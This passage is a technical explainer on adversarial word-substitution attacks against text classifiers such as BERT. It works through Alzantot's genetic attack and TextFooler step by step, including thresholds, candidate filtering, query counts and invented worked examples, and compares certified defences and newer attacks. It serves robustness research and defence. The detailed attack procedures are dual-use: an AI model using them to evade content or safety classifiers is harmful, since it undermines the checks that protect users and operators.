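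TextAttack's limit is therefore a cosine of 0.75 for unit-length vectors, compared with 0.875 under the paper's description. Of the eight invented neighbours, the paper's limit keeps two and the library's keeps four. Morris and colleagues also give the attack's threshold as 0.75, but several of them helped develop TextAttack, so this is not independent confirmation. The developers may have misapplied the published number or copied a squared distance from the original code without noting the difference, although they did note it for TextFooler.

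Later papers have adopted the library's values. Chiang and Lee list a mean squared distance of 0.5 for Alzantot's attack and a cosine of 0.5 for TextFooler. They cite the original papers for both, but the limits in those papers are different.

This kind of discrepancy can easily arise in OpenAttack, where the default threshold is 0.5 and the default measure is Euclidean distance. A single option switches the measure to cosine distance, usually defined as one minus the cosine, but leaves the threshold at 0.5. For unit-length vectors, this lowers the minimum cosine allowed from 0.875 to 0.5, which is nearly the full range of the table above. To make an attack reproducible, a report therefore needs to give N, the distance measure and whether the vectors have unit length, as well as the threshold.

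### Drift when an attack replaces a word twice

The threshold δ applies to each replacement separately, so an attack that replaces the same word more than once may end with a word much further from the original than δ allows, even though each step satisfies δ. This is a form of semantic drift, the loss of meaning that builds up over several changes.

The worst case is easy to calculate. Let one step turn the vector through an angle $\theta$ with $\cos\theta = c$. Two steps can turn it through at most $2\theta$, and this happens when the second step continues in the same direction as the first. The final cosine is then

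$$\cos 2\theta = 2c^2 - 1.$$

With $c = 0.75$, this is $2 \times 0.5625 - 1 = 0.125$, so the angle grows from 41° to 83°. Counter-fitting stops pushing antonyms apart at 90°, so two permitted steps can end almost as far from the original word as its antonym is meant to be.

| Least cosine per step | Lowest cosine after two steps |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 0.875 | 0.53 |
| 0.75 | 0.125 |
| 0.7 | −0.02 |
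| 0.5 | −0.5 |

Real drift will usually be smaller, because the maximum requires the second step to continue in the same direction as the first and a word to exist at the end point. But even if the second step is at right angles to the first, the final cosine is $0.75^2 = 0.5625$, well below a limit of 0.75. For example, two substitutions might change "commend" to "recommend" and then, through the other sense of "recommend", to "urge".

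As the paper describes it, Alzantot's attack can replace a word that is itself a replacement. Its replacement routine accepts a text that the attack has already modified, picks a word and looks up that word's neighbours, and the published steps don't exclude words that have already been replaced. The attack runs for up to 20 rounds, so in principle the same position could change many times.

If an attack can replace the same word repeatedly, the final word may be further from the original than the distance threshold δ allows. TextAttack prevents this in both Alzantot's attack and TextFooler by letting each word change only once. Yoo and colleagues impose the same rule on every search algorithm in their benchmark. Each replacement is then a single step from the original word, so δ limits the total change at that position. For Alzantot's attack, TextAttack measures word distance from the current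 text instead of the original text. The rule makes this setting harmless, because any word that the attack may still change is the original word.

Allowing each word to be replaced only once restricts the search. Suppose an attack replaces "terrible" with "horrific" but, after changing other words, would do better with "horrifying". The attack can no longer switch, even if both words are close to "terrible". A search that allowed repeated changes but always measured the distance from the original word would protect equally well against drift and could still correct an early choice. Neither approach limits the combined effect of changes at different positions. Ten permitted replacements can together change what the text means, so attacks also need limits on the whole text.

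### Which bad candidates the threshold removes

A threshold is useful if good replacements have higher cosines than bad ones. Chiang and Lee tested this with the words that TextFooler had changed in the AG News texts. For each word, they collected matched-sense synonyms from WordNet, along with several types of unsuitable replacement. They also drew random words from the AG News training data, some ranked 50th to 550th by frequency and others ranked around 10,000th. They used the cosine threshold as a detector to separate matched-sense synonyms from one other type at a time.

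The detector's score is the area under its precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of accepted words that are matched-sense synonyms, and recall is the share of all matched-sense synonyms that the detector accepts. The curve plots precision against recall at every possible threshold. An area of 1 means that at some threshold the detector accepts every matched-sense synonym and no other words.

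| Type to separate from matched-sense synonyms | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random frequent words | 0.900 |
| Synonyms of another sense | 0.627 |
| Inflected or derived forms | 0.433 |

The three high scores are less useful to an attacker than they look. WordNet supplied antonyms for both counter-fitting and this test, so a good score on antonyms was likely. Random words would rarely be among a word's 50 nearest neighbours, so the neighbour count removes most of them before the threshold applies. The test also leaves out the largest group of doubtful candidates, the "others", such as "remit" for "team". These are much closer to the original word than random words are, so the scores for random words are a poor guide to how well the threshold handles them.

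The 0.627 for synonyms of another sense is expected when each word has a single vector. The cosine between "recommend" and "urge" is the same in a film review as in travel advice, so no threshold can accept the swap in one and reject it in the other.

Chiang and Lee interpret the score of 0.433 for inflected and derived forms as worse than chance, which they put at 0.5. They conclude that words such as "recommends" tend to be closer to "recommend" than its true synonyms are. But chance is 0.5 only if the pool has as many synonyms as inflected and derived forms, because the precision of random guessing equals the share of correct words in the pool. If synonyms were the minority, 0.433 could be at or above chance. The score alone is therefore not enough to conclude that inflected forms are closer, but it is enough to conclude that the threshold separates them badly from synonyms.

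If inflected forms are closer to the original word than synonyms are, a stricter threshold lowers the share of synonyms among the candidates. Suppose a word has four synonyms with cosines of 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 and 0.55, and four inflected forms with cosines of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60. A threshold of 0.5 keeps all eight words, half of which are synonyms. A threshold of 0.7 keeps two synonyms and three inflected forms, and a threshold of 0.88 keeps only two inflected forms.

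The swaps in successful attacks on a BERT classifier for AG News shifted similarly. In these attacks, TextFooler used a threshold of 0.5 and TFAdjusted used 0.9.

| Type of replacement | TextFooler | TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Matched-sense synonyms | 0.8% | 4.3% |
| Synonyms of another sense | 3.3% | 9.6% |
| Inflected or derived forms | 5.0% | 43.2% |
| Others | 90.9% | 42.9% |
| Total number of swaps | 49,510 | 1,227 |

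The stricter settings cut the number of "others" from 45,008 to 526. The share of matched-sense synonyms rose about fivefold, but the share of inflected and derived forms rose more than eightfold. Chiang and Lee found a similar pattern for three other classifiers, where these forms made up 39% to 42% of TFAdjusted's swaps. These changes can't be attributed to the word threshold alone, because TFAdjusted also has a stricter limit on sentence similarity and a grammar checker. The checker should have reduced the number of wrong inflections, but it misses many.

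In one output, TFAdjusted changed "Chavez Recall Vote" to "Chavez Recall Voted" and "world oil market" to "world oil marketed". Both swaps are ungrammatical, but a measure of similarity in meaning is unlikely to reject them because a reader can still recover the meaning. Other inflected forms make a fair test of the classifier. In a review shown by Morris and colleagues, TFAdjusted changed "Skip the film" to "Skip the films", which was enough to change a BERT classifier's label, although the sentence is still grammatical and still advises against seeing the film. A tester who wants only synonyms has to exclude inflected forms with a separate rule, because raising δ will remove many of the synonyms first.

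## Running Alzantot's genetic attack

Alzantot's attack runs a genetic algorithm on a population of altered texts, using the neighbour count and the distance threshold to limit replacements. One routine makes every new replacement, changing a single word each time it runs.

### How the attack replaces a word

The attacker first chooses a target label, such as "positive" for a negative review. The routine then takes a text, which may already contain replacements, and follows five steps. The settings come from Alzantot and colleagues.

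1. Pick a word at random, with probability proportional to the number of neighbours it has within δ = 0.5. Never pick common articles and prepositions, such as "a" and "to".
2. Find the word's N = 8 nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted space.
3. Drop any neighbour further away than δ.
4. Put each remaining candidate into the text and score it with a language model, which estimates how probable a sequence of words is. Keep the K = 4 candidates with the best scores.
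5. Query the victim model with each of these versions and keep the one with the highest score for the target label.

Step 4 ranks the candidates but sets no minimum score. If four or fewer remain after step 3, the language model removes none of them, even if they all read badly. This would happen with the invented word in the previous section, which has only two candidates within the paper's distance limit.

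The language model also had very little context. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) report in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* that it was slow, which limited Alzantot and colleagues to one word on each side of the replacement. This may explain the awkward phrase "the one part I regarded slightly funny" in their sample review. Its input would have been only "I regarded slightly", which leaves out the next word, where the phrase goes wrong.

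As published, step 5 takes the highest-scoring candidate even if it scores lower than the word already in the text. The versions in TextAttack and OpenAttack accept a replacement only if it raises the score. If no candidate does, TextAttack tries to replace a different word and OpenAttack leaves the text as it is.

### How the population develops

The attack starts by running the routine 60 times on the original text, which gives 60 variants with one replacement each. It then runs for up to 20 rounds, called generations. In each generation it does the following:

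- It queries the victim for the target-label score of every variant. If the victim gives the best variant the target label, the attack stops and returns that text.
- Otherwise, it copies the best variant into the next generation unchanged.
- It fills the other 59 places with new texts. For each one it draws two parents, with probability proportional to their scores, and takes each word from one parent or the other with equal chance. This is called crossover.
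- It runs the replacement routine once on each new text. This is called mutation.

Alzantot and colleagues also capped the share of changed words at 20% for film reviews and 25% for the shorter texts in their second task. They counted an attack as a failure if it exceeded the cap or ran out of generations.

Crossover can produce texts that break the constraints. It introduces no new words, so each replacement stays as close to the original word as it was. But a text can inherit enough changes from both parents to exceed the cap, and it can end up with adjacent replacements that the language model never scored together. Yoo and colleagues point out that the original code doesn't check for this, and they added a check to their own version. TextAttack has the same check as an option, but its ready-made version of the attack turns it off.

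The search needs many queries. With four candidates per replacement, the first population takes up to 240 queries, and each generation takes up to 60 for the scores and 236 for the mutations. An attack that fails after 20 generations can use about 6,200 queries, although storing earlier results would reduce this. Morris and colleagues ran this search and TextFooler's under the same constraints, and the genetic algorithm made over 40 times as many queries.

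### One generation on a short sentence

This example uses a population of four instead of 60, and all the scores are invented. The sentence is "Even the kids in the audience considered the acting terrible and the plot slightly silly". It has 15 words, so the 20% cap allows three changes. The victim labels the sentence negative and gives "positive" a score of 0.20.

Suppose the words in the sentence have a total of 20 neighbours within δ, and six of these belong to "terrible". The routine then picks "terrible" with a probability of 30%. Two of its eight nearest neighbours are farther than δ, and the language model keeps "horrible", "awful", "dreadful" and "horrific" from the other six. The victim's positive scores for these are 0.22, 0.21, 0.25 and 0.31, so the routine chooses "horrific". Three more runs complete the first population.

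| Variant | Replacement | Positive score | Chance of selection at each draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "terrible" → "horrific" | 0.31 | 30% |
| B | "kids" → "youngsters" | 0.27 | 26% |
| C | "considered" → "regarded" | 0.24 | 23% |
| D | "audience" → "crowd" | 0.22 | 21% |

The victim still labels all four negative, so the attack copies A and creates three new texts. For one of them, it draws A and B as parents. These differ at two positions, so the new text is equally likely to inherit both changes, only "horrific", only "youngsters", or neither. Suppose it inherits both, and mutation then changes "considered" to "regarded". The result is "Even the youngsters in the audience regarded the acting horrific and the plot slightly silly". If its positive score is 0.54, the attack finds the new label when it scores the next generation, and stops. The text has three changes, the most the cap allows,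 and is ungrammatical because "regarded" needs "as".

A text with parents A and D might inherit neither change, and mutation would then start again from the original sentence. This lets the search discard replacements that turn out not to help. For reasons like this, Alzantot and colleagues expected the population to produce successful texts with fewer changes.

### The 2018 results

Alzantot and colleagues attacked an LSTM, a type of network that reads a text word by word. They used 1,000 correctly classified IMDB reviews, each shortened to at most 100 words.

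They also attacked a classifier on 500 sentence pairs from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). The classifier, a simpler network with 83% accuracy on unseen pairs, decides whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The attack could change only the second sentence, and had to change the classifier's output from "entailment" to "contradiction" or the reverse.

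| Task and search | Attack success rate | Average share of words changed |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, genetic algorithm | 97% | 14.7% |
| IMDB, greedy baseline | 52% | 19% |
| SNLI, genetic algorithm | 70% | 23% |

The greedy baseline runs the replacement routine repeatedly on one text, with no population. Its lower success rate shows that the genetic algorithm improves on random word choice, but not that it beats a more selective greedy search such as TextFooler's. The baseline also makes far fewer queries (80 on a 100-word review, if it makes 20 changes with four candidates each), so some of the genetic algorithm's advantage may come from trying more texts.

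Successful attacks took an average of 43.5 seconds on IMDB and 5 seconds on SNLI, using one graphics processor. These times and success rates were measured on small networks from 2018, so they are weak evidence of how well the attack would work against a current classifier.

Alzantot and colleagues attribute the lower success rate on SNLI to its short sentences. The second sentence averages nine words, so the 25% cap allows two changes, compared with 20 in a 100-word review. The greedy baseline never succeeded under this cap. One successful attack replaced "runner" with "racer" in "A runner wants to head for the finish line", which changed the predicted label from entailment to contradiction. The stricter goal may also have made SNLI harder, since a change from "entailment" to "neutral" didn't count.

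A genetic algorithm may be unnecessary for texts this short. If five of the nine words have four candidates each, there are only 180 ways to change one or two of them. An attacker could try them all with less computation than it takes to create the first population.

### What the volunteers judged

Alzantot and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to label 100 altered reviews as positive or negative, and 92.3% of the answers matched the original label. This is evidence that most of the attack's successes were real errors by the classifier. The 92.3% figure would be easier to interpret if the volunteers had also labelled unaltered reviews, because people sometimes disagree about those too.

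The volunteers then compared 100 altered reviews with their originals, rating each pair from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The average was 2.23, only slightly nearer to "very similar" than the scale's midpoint of 2.5, though Alzantot and colleagues describe it as a small difference.

The two results are compatible, because a reader can often tell whether a review is positive from the words that haven't changed. The study is stronger evidence that the attack preserves sentiment than that it preserves meaning. When Morris and colleagues later asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, the average rating was 2.70 on a scale where 5 meant strong agreement.

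### Jia and colleagues' fixed sets

Jia and colleagues kept the count-and-radius rule but objected to how the attack applies it. The attack looks up neighbours and computes language-model scores from the current text, so each replacement can affect which others it may make. In the example above, the language model might accept "somewhat" for "slightly" before "silly" but not before "goofy". The attack could then reach "somewhat goofy" only by changing "slightly" first. This makes it hard to define the full set of permitted texts, and the attack has to recompute the scores as the text changes.

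Their other objection was that replacing the same word repeatedly can cause its meaning to drift. In one test, they linked each word in a 50,000-word vocabulary to its permitted neighbours, then grouped all words connected by any chain of links. One group contained 19,122 words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible", which suggests that a series of permitted replacements could turn a word into its opposite. A further 24,389 words had no neighbours within the distance threshold, so the attack cannot replace about half the vocabulary.

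Jia and colleagues solved both problems by computing the permitted replacements once, from the original text. Let $S(x_i)$ be the neighbours of the word at position $i$ that satisfy both N and δ. The permitted words at that position are

$$A_i = \{x_i\} \cup \{\, w \in S(x_i) : \log P(\ldots w \ldots) \geq \log P(\ldots x_i \ldots) - 5 \,\}.$$

$P$ is the probability that a faster language model assigns to the word and the six words on each side of it. If the logarithm is natural, a replacement can make this passage up to about 148 times less probable and still pass the filter. Unlike the top-four rule, this filter can reject every candidate.

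A permitted text is then any combination of one word from each $A_i$. The median IMDB review has $10^{31}$ such texts. The definition doesn't cap the number of changed words, but TextAttack's version of this variant keeps the 20% cap. TextAttack recommends the variant over the original attack because the original's language model is slow.

The language model checks each replacement only against the original context, so two replacements that are each acceptable may not work together. Some replacements are unacceptable even on their own. In randomly chosen outputs of the attack against an ordinary classifier, "the worst writing" became "the toughest writing", "this beautiful movie" became "this handsome movie", and "wait till this comes out" became "wait unless this comes out". "Toughest" is a serious error in a sentiment test because it removes much of the criticism.

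### Proving that no permitted substitution works

An attack that fails doesn't prove that a classifier is robust, because the search may have missed a successful text. Fixed sets make a proof possible, since they list every word that can appear at each position. Jia and colleagues use a method called interval bound propagation:

1. For each position, take the vectors that the classifier uses for all the permitted words. Record the lowest and highest value of each coordinate.
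2. Calculate the lowest and highest value that each unit in the next layer of the network could have. For example, if $a$ lies between 0 and 1 and $b$ between 3 and 5, then $2a - b$ lies between −5 and −1.
3. Repeat this for every layer, up to the final scores.
4. If the classifier outputs the correct label for every combination of scores within these ranges, no permitted text can change its prediction.

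This takes roughly one pass through the network, however many texts the sets allow. But the ranges can be too wide, because they include combinations of values that no actual text produces. The method can therefore fail to prove that a classifier is robust on a text even when it is.

The method rarely proves anything about ordinary classifiers, so Jia and colleagues also trained classifiers to keep the worst-case error within these ranges low. They compared this with ordinary training and with data augmentation, which adds randomly altered texts to the training data. Alzantot and colleagues had already tried adding 1,000 adversarial examples to the training data and found no improvement on new texts. These are the results for a convolutional network (CNN), which looks at short runs of words, on 1,000 IMDB reviews:

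| Training method | Accuracy under the genetic attack | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Data augmentation | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Worst-case training | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The true accuracy against all permitted texts lies between the two figures. With worst-case training they differ by 0.8 percentage points, so the genetic attack missed a successful change in at most eight of the 1,000 reviews. These reviews may have been unusually easy cases, since Jia and colleagues found that the attack either fooled this network with a couple of changes or failed. With data augmentation, the gap is too wide to tell whether the attack missed many successes or the ranges were too loose.

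Calculating the proofs for the 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the attack took over 3 hours. Worst-case training made the network more robust but reduced its accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%.

A proof covers only the replacements in the sets, so it doesn't apply to a good synonym that they omit. If the sets include "toughest" for "worst", the classifier has to give the same label to both versions, even if a reader would not. A classifier could also appear robust by relying on words that the attack can't replace. To prevent this on IMDB, Jia and colleagues deleted every word that had no counter-fitted vector before giving the text to the classifier.

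### A 2026 defence with the same limits

Bouri and colleagues use the same rule in S-GBT, with eight neighbours and a Euclidean distance of 0.5. They bound how much each output $F_i$ of the network can change when the input vectors shift by $h$:

$$|F_i(x+h) - F_i(x)| \leq \sum_j M_{ij}\,|h_j| + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k} T_{ijk}\,|h_j|\,|h_k|.$$

$M$ limits how fast the output changes as the input changes, and $T$ limits how fast that rate changes. Training penalises large values of both. If the correct label's score leads the others by more than the bounds allow the scores to shift, no permitted replacement can change the prediction.

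The paper reports these results for a CNN on IMDB and on Yahoo Answers, a dataset of questions on ten topics. "Clean" is accuracy on unaltered texts, and "attacked" is accuracy under the genetic attack.

| Defence | IMDB, clean | IMDB, attacked | Yahoo, clean | Yahoo, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.7% | 2.6% | 72.6% | 7.2% |
| Interval bounds | 81.7% | 76.0% | 63.1% | 54.9% |
| Limit on $M$ only | 90.2% | 76.6% | 72.8% | 66.1% |
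| S-GBT | 79.4% | 83.0% | 63.3% | 89.0% |

S-GBT's accuracy seems to rise under attack because Bouri and colleagues attack only texts that the classifier labels correctly. Its 89.0% on Yahoo is therefore a share of the 63.3% of clean texts it labels correctly, or about 56% of all texts. The paper defines the measure the same way for every defence, but only S-GBT scores higher under attack than on clean texts. If the other figures are shares of all texts, limiting $M$ alone would outperform S-GBT on both datasets.

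Figures of this kind count the texts on which an attack failed. The abstract calls them "certified robust accuracy", although there is no proof that these texts are robust. Bouri and colleagues ran the attack in OpenAttack, whose version differs from the 2018 one in having no language-model filter, no cap on changed words and a default population of 20. It does take neighbours only from the original words, which prevents repeated replacements from drifting away from them.

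Other certification methods define the permitted words differently. *CluCERT* (2025), which certifies large language models, starts from WordNet and adds nearest neighbours and specialist word lists. Because its proofs cover different replacements from those of Jia and colleagues, its certified accuracy isn't directly comparable with theirs.

### A 2026 attack with fewer limits

*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) presents a genetic attack called GAversary. The attack limits the number of neighbours but does not constrain part of speech or similarity in meaning, and the paper mentions no distance threshold. GAversary uses counter-fitted vectors and picks words at random, excluding very common ones such as "the" and "and".

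GAversary proposes replacements by hiding a word, estimating a vector for the gap from up to four words on each side, and looking for vectors close to that estimate. GloVe has no vector for a gap, and the paper doesn't explain how the attack makes this estimate. The population size is also unclear, because the text gives 60 while the table of settings gives 20, with up to 30 generations.

Singh and colleagues compared GAversary with A2T and with BAE, an attack that gets its candidate replacements from BERT. They ran the attacks against a BERT classifier on short film reviews (MR) and AG News. The classifier's accuracy before the attacks was 84.2% on MR and 95.1% on AG News.

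| Attack | MR: accuracy after attack | MR: words changed | MR: queries | AG News: accuracy after attack | AG News: words changed | AG News: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 59.8% | 12.0% | 18 | 82.9% | 7.7% | 27 |
| BAE | 36.5% | 13.7% | 63 | 81.6% | 7.3% | 123 |
| GAversary | 19.5% | 20.7% | 133 | 73.2% | 12.3% | 218 |

These accuracies correspond to GAversary success rates of about 77% on MR and 23% on AG News. Singh and colleagues credit the genetic algorithm's ability to explore. But A2T's cosine threshold of 0.8 rules out many replacements that GAversary can use, so the results don't show which search is better.

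Many attacks may have succeeded in the starting population, before any crossover, so evolution may have played only a small part. GAversary makes up to five replacements in each variant before the first generation. The reported shares of changed words come to about four words in an average MR review, which has 20 words, and about five in an average AG News text, which has 43. Running the starting population alone would show how many attacks succeed without crossover.

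Some replacements change facts or break the grammar. In one news story, "Congress Passes Bill" became "Senate Passes Bill", and in a film review, "over the screen" became "over per screen". Singh and colleagues recommend the attack for offline security tests in which exposing weaknesses matters more than keeping the text realistic.

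## Running TextFooler

TextFooler goes through the words of a single text once, starting with the word that most influences the victim model. It has no population and makes no random choices, so two runs against the same victim give the same result.

### Ranking the words

The attack measures a word's influence by deleting it and querying the victim with the rest of the text. Let $X$ be the text, $Y$ its correct label, $X_{\setminus w}$ the text without word $w$, and $F_Y$ the victim's score for $Y$. Jin and colleagues define the importance of $w$ as

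$$I_w = \begin{cases} F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w}) & \text{if the label stays } Y, \\[4pt] \bigl(F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w})\bigr) + \bigl(F_{\bar Y}(X_{\setminus w}) - F_{\bar Y}(X)\bigr) & \text{if the label becomes } \bar Y. \end{cases}$$

TextFooler scores a word's importance by how much the correct label's score falls when the word is deleted. If the deletion changes the prediction, TextFooler also adds the rise in the new label's score, which gives such words extra weight.

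With only two labels, the extra term doesn't change the order of the words. The two scores sum to 1, so the wrong label's score rises by as much as the correct label's falls, and the term doubles a word's importance when deleting it flips the label. Those words would rank first anyway, because a deletion that flips the label lowers the correct label's score further than one that doesn't.

With more labels, the order can change. Suppose a news classifier gives "World" 0.60 and "Business" 0.20. Deleting one word lowers "World" to 0.35 and raises "Business" to 0.45, so the word's importance is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. Deleting another word lowers "World" to 0.32 but leaves it as the top label, so that word's importance is 0.28. The first word ranks higher, although deleting it lowered the "World" score less.

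Other versions of the attack rank words slightly differently. The deletion ranking that Yoo and colleagues benchmarked uses only the fall in the correct label's score. *TextFool*, an undated draft of the same work by Jin, Jin and colleagues, replaces each word with an "unknown" token instead of deleting it. Yoo and colleagues found that deletion and the unknown token perform about equally well.

After ranking the words, the attack removes stop words from the ranking. These are common words, such as "the" and "when", that it must not replace. TextAttack's list also contains "not", "no" and "never", so the attack can't reverse a sentence's meaning by changing its negation. But the list also includes "empty", so the attack can't test whether a classifier relies too heavily on that word in a film review. In the spaceflight headline quoted earlier, TextAttack's version changed "On" to "Around"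 even though "on" is a stop word, perhaps because of the capital letter. Before relying on the list, it helps to check how an implementation handles capitals.

As published, TextFooler queries the classifier once for every stop word before discarding it. Filtering out the stop words first would avoid those queries without changing the ranking of the other words.

### Choosing each replacement

For each remaining word, in order of importance, the attack does the following:

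1. It takes up to N = 50 nearest neighbours whose cosine similarity to the word is above δ (0.7 in the paper, 0.5 in TextAttack).
2. It keeps the candidates with the same part of speech as the original word, such as adjectives for an adjective.
3. It puts each candidate into the text and compares the sentence encodings before and after the change, using the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE). It keeps the candidates whose similarity is above ε.
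4. It queries the victim with each version that remains.
5. If any version gets a wrong label, it returns the one most similar in meaning to the original text, and the attack has succeeded.
6. Otherwise, it keeps the version with the lowest score for the correct label, as long as this is lower than the current score. It then moves to the next word.

The attack fails if it reaches the end of the list without changing the label. Unlike Alzantot's attack, it has no cap on the share of words it may change.

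The preference for similar meaning in step 5 affects only the last replacement. If an attack changes five words, it chooses the first four replacements by how much they lower the score and considers meaning only through the yes-or-no filters. The comparison in step 3 also allows the meaning to drift, because the published pseudocode compares each version with the text just before the latest swap, not with the original. TextAttack follows the pseudocode in this comparison.

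*RL-ATTACK* (2026) criticises TextFooler and similar attacks for not being optimised to exploit a particular model's weaknesses. But this makes them useful for comparing classifiers, because the rules for acceptable changes are the same for each one.

### An attack on a ten-word review

All the scores and candidate lists in this example are invented. The text is "The plot is predictable and the jokes are painfully dull", and the victim labels it negative with a score of 0.92. The attack deletes each word in turn. Five of the ten are stop words, which leaves these:

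| Word deleted | Negative score without it | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.45 (label flips) | 0.94 |
| predictable | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| painfully | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| jokes | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| plot | 0.90 | 0.02 |

The attack starts with "dull". Six of its 50 neighbours are above δ: "boring", "tedious", "bland", "drab", "blunt" and "boredom". The part-of-speech check removes "boredom", which is a noun. "Blunt" is an adjective, but it matches the sense of "dull" that applies to knives. The sentence check rejects it because the similarity is 0.74, below the ε of 0.80.

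The victim's negative scores for the other four are 0.93 for "boring", 0.90 for "tedious", 0.84 for "bland" and 0.81 for "drab". None of these words changes the label, so the attack keeps "drab" and moves to "predictable", which has three candidates that pass the filters.

| Replacement for "predictable" | Negative score | Similarity to the original text |
|---|---|---|
| foreseeable | 0.41 | 0.86 |
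| unsurprising | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| formulaic | 0.58 | 0.91 |

"Formulaic" is the closest in meaning but leaves the label negative. The other two flip it, and the attack selects "unsurprising" because it is the more similar of the two, even though "foreseeable" lowers the score further. The result is "The plot is unsurprising and the jokes are painfully drab", with a perturbation rate of 20%.

The attack used 18 queries: one for the original text, ten for the deletions, four for "dull" and three for "predictable". In general, a text of $n$ words takes

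$$1 + n + \sum_j m_j$$

queries, where $m_j$ is the number of candidates that pass the filters for the $j$th word tried. Tighter filters reduce the queries for each word, but the attack may then have to try more words.

The attack doesn't check afterwards whether "drab" was necessary, and "unsurprising" might have flipped the label by itself. A tester can check this by restoring each changed word in turn and querying the victim model again. Here, that could halve the perturbation rate with one or two extra queries.

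### The 2019 results

Jin and colleagues attacked a version of BERT with 110 million parameters, a leading classifier at the time. They used 1,000 texts from each dataset. The datasets included the reviews and news items described earlier, a set of real and fake news articles, and MultiNLI, which has sentence pairs like SNLI's but from more varied sources. For sentence pairs, the attack could change only the second sentence, and any wrong label counted as a success.

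| Dataset | Average words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Sentence similarity | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 0.65 | 166 |
| IMDB | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 0.86 | 1,134 |
| Yelp | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 0.74 | 827 |
| AG News | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 0.57 | 357 |
| Fake news | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 0.76 | 4,403 |
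| SNLI | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 0.45 | 60 |
| MultiNLI | 11 | 85.1% | 9.6% | 15.2% | 0.57 | 78 |

(The paper's running text gives 95.6% and 6.8% for Yelp, which are the figures from an earlier version.)

The attack succeeded on about 85% of the IMDB reviews that BERT had labelled correctly, and on about 96% of the SNLI pairs. It changed about 13 words in an average IMDB review. Older networks were easier to fool. On IMDB, a convolutional network's accuracy fell from 89.2% to 0.0% with 3.5% of words changed, and an LSTM's fell from 89.8% to 0.3% with 5.1% changed. The fake news classifier was the most resistant, and Jin and colleagues report that it was much easier to make it label a real article fake than to make it label a fake one real.

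Jin and colleagues suggest using sentence similarity and the perturbation rate together to judge how much the attack changed a text. But across the text classification results, the perturbation rate accounts for 94% of the variation in average similarity. The similarity averages therefore add little to the count of changed words, and we can't use them to judge whether the replacements were good.

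They also tested whether texts that fooled one model would fool another. BERT correctly labelled 90.2% of the altered IMDB reviews that had fooled the convolutional network, close to its accuracy on unaltered reviews. This is some evidence that the reviews kept their original sentiment, since BERT would probably have changed its answers if the swaps had reversed it. On SNLI, models correctly labelled only 49% to 68% of the altered texts that had fooled another model. Either the models share weaknesses or many swaps changed the correct answer, and this test can't show which.

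In a small experiment on defence, Jin and colleagues retrained BERT with successful adversarial examples added to its training data. Its accuracy under a new attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7% on MR and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI. The attack also had to change more words, but it still succeeded on most texts.

Like the genetic attack's 2018 results, these results are weak evidence about current classifiers, but the attack is still in use. *ZeroGAR* (2026), a benchmark of models that classify network nodes with attached text, uses TextAttack's version of TextFooler as its main word-level attack.

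### How much the word ranking helps

To test the ranking, Jin and colleagues replaced it with a random choice of words and kept the share of changed words the same.

| BERT's accuracy | MR | AG News | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 86.0% | 94.2% | 89.4% |
| After, with ranking | 11.5% | 12.5% | 4.0% |
| After, with random words | 68.3% | 80.8% | 59.2% |

The ranking makes a large difference here because the number of changes is fixed. An average MR review allows three or four changes, and random selection often uses them on words that hardly affect the prediction.

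Deletion ranking has almost no advantage in success rate over random order if the attack can keep replacing words until it runs out. Yoo and colleagues compared the two orders with no cap on changes and a strict word threshold of 0.9. On MR, the attack succeeded against BERT on 17.0% of texts with deletion ranking and 17.6% with random order. On the longer Yelp reviews, ranking did slightly better, at 33.7% against 29.9%. Random order needed fewer queries on MR, 12 against 29, because it doesn't need a query for every word before it starts.

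*Don't Search for a Search Method* (Berger, Riezler and colleagues, 2021) offers an explanation. At a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9, words in the counter-fitted vocabulary have an average of only 0.72 neighbours. Most words therefore can't be replaced, and an attack can try the few available replacements in almost any order.

They also ran both versions on MR with 50 neighbours per word and no filters. Ranking succeeded on 99.8% of texts and random order on 99.6%, but ranking changed 16.4% of the words and random order 20.2%. Ranking used fewer queries this time, about 148 against 173, because finding the influential words early saved more queries than the deletions required. The main benefit of ranking in an uncapped attack is that it changes fewer words, which a tester who reports only the success rate could miss.

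### What the human judges found

Jin and colleagues had people rate 100 MR reviews altered to attack the LSTM and 100 SNLI pairs altered to attack BERT. Two judges completed each task. All the judges were native English speakers with a university-level education who had passed a trial batch.

The judges rated grammar from 1 to 5 and assigned labels to a shuffled mix of original and altered texts. They then compared each altered text with its original, and Jin and colleagues scored "similar" as 1, "ambiguous" as 0.5 and "dissimilar" as 0. The *TextFool* draft reports the same kinds of ratings, but its results are quite different.

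| Measure | MR, published | MR, draft | SNLI, published | SNLI, draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar, original texts | 4.22 | 4.22 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| Grammar, altered texts | 4.01 | 3.31 | 4.27 | 3.91 |
| Same label for both versions | 92% | 83% | 85% | 72% |
| Similarity in meaning | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.59 |

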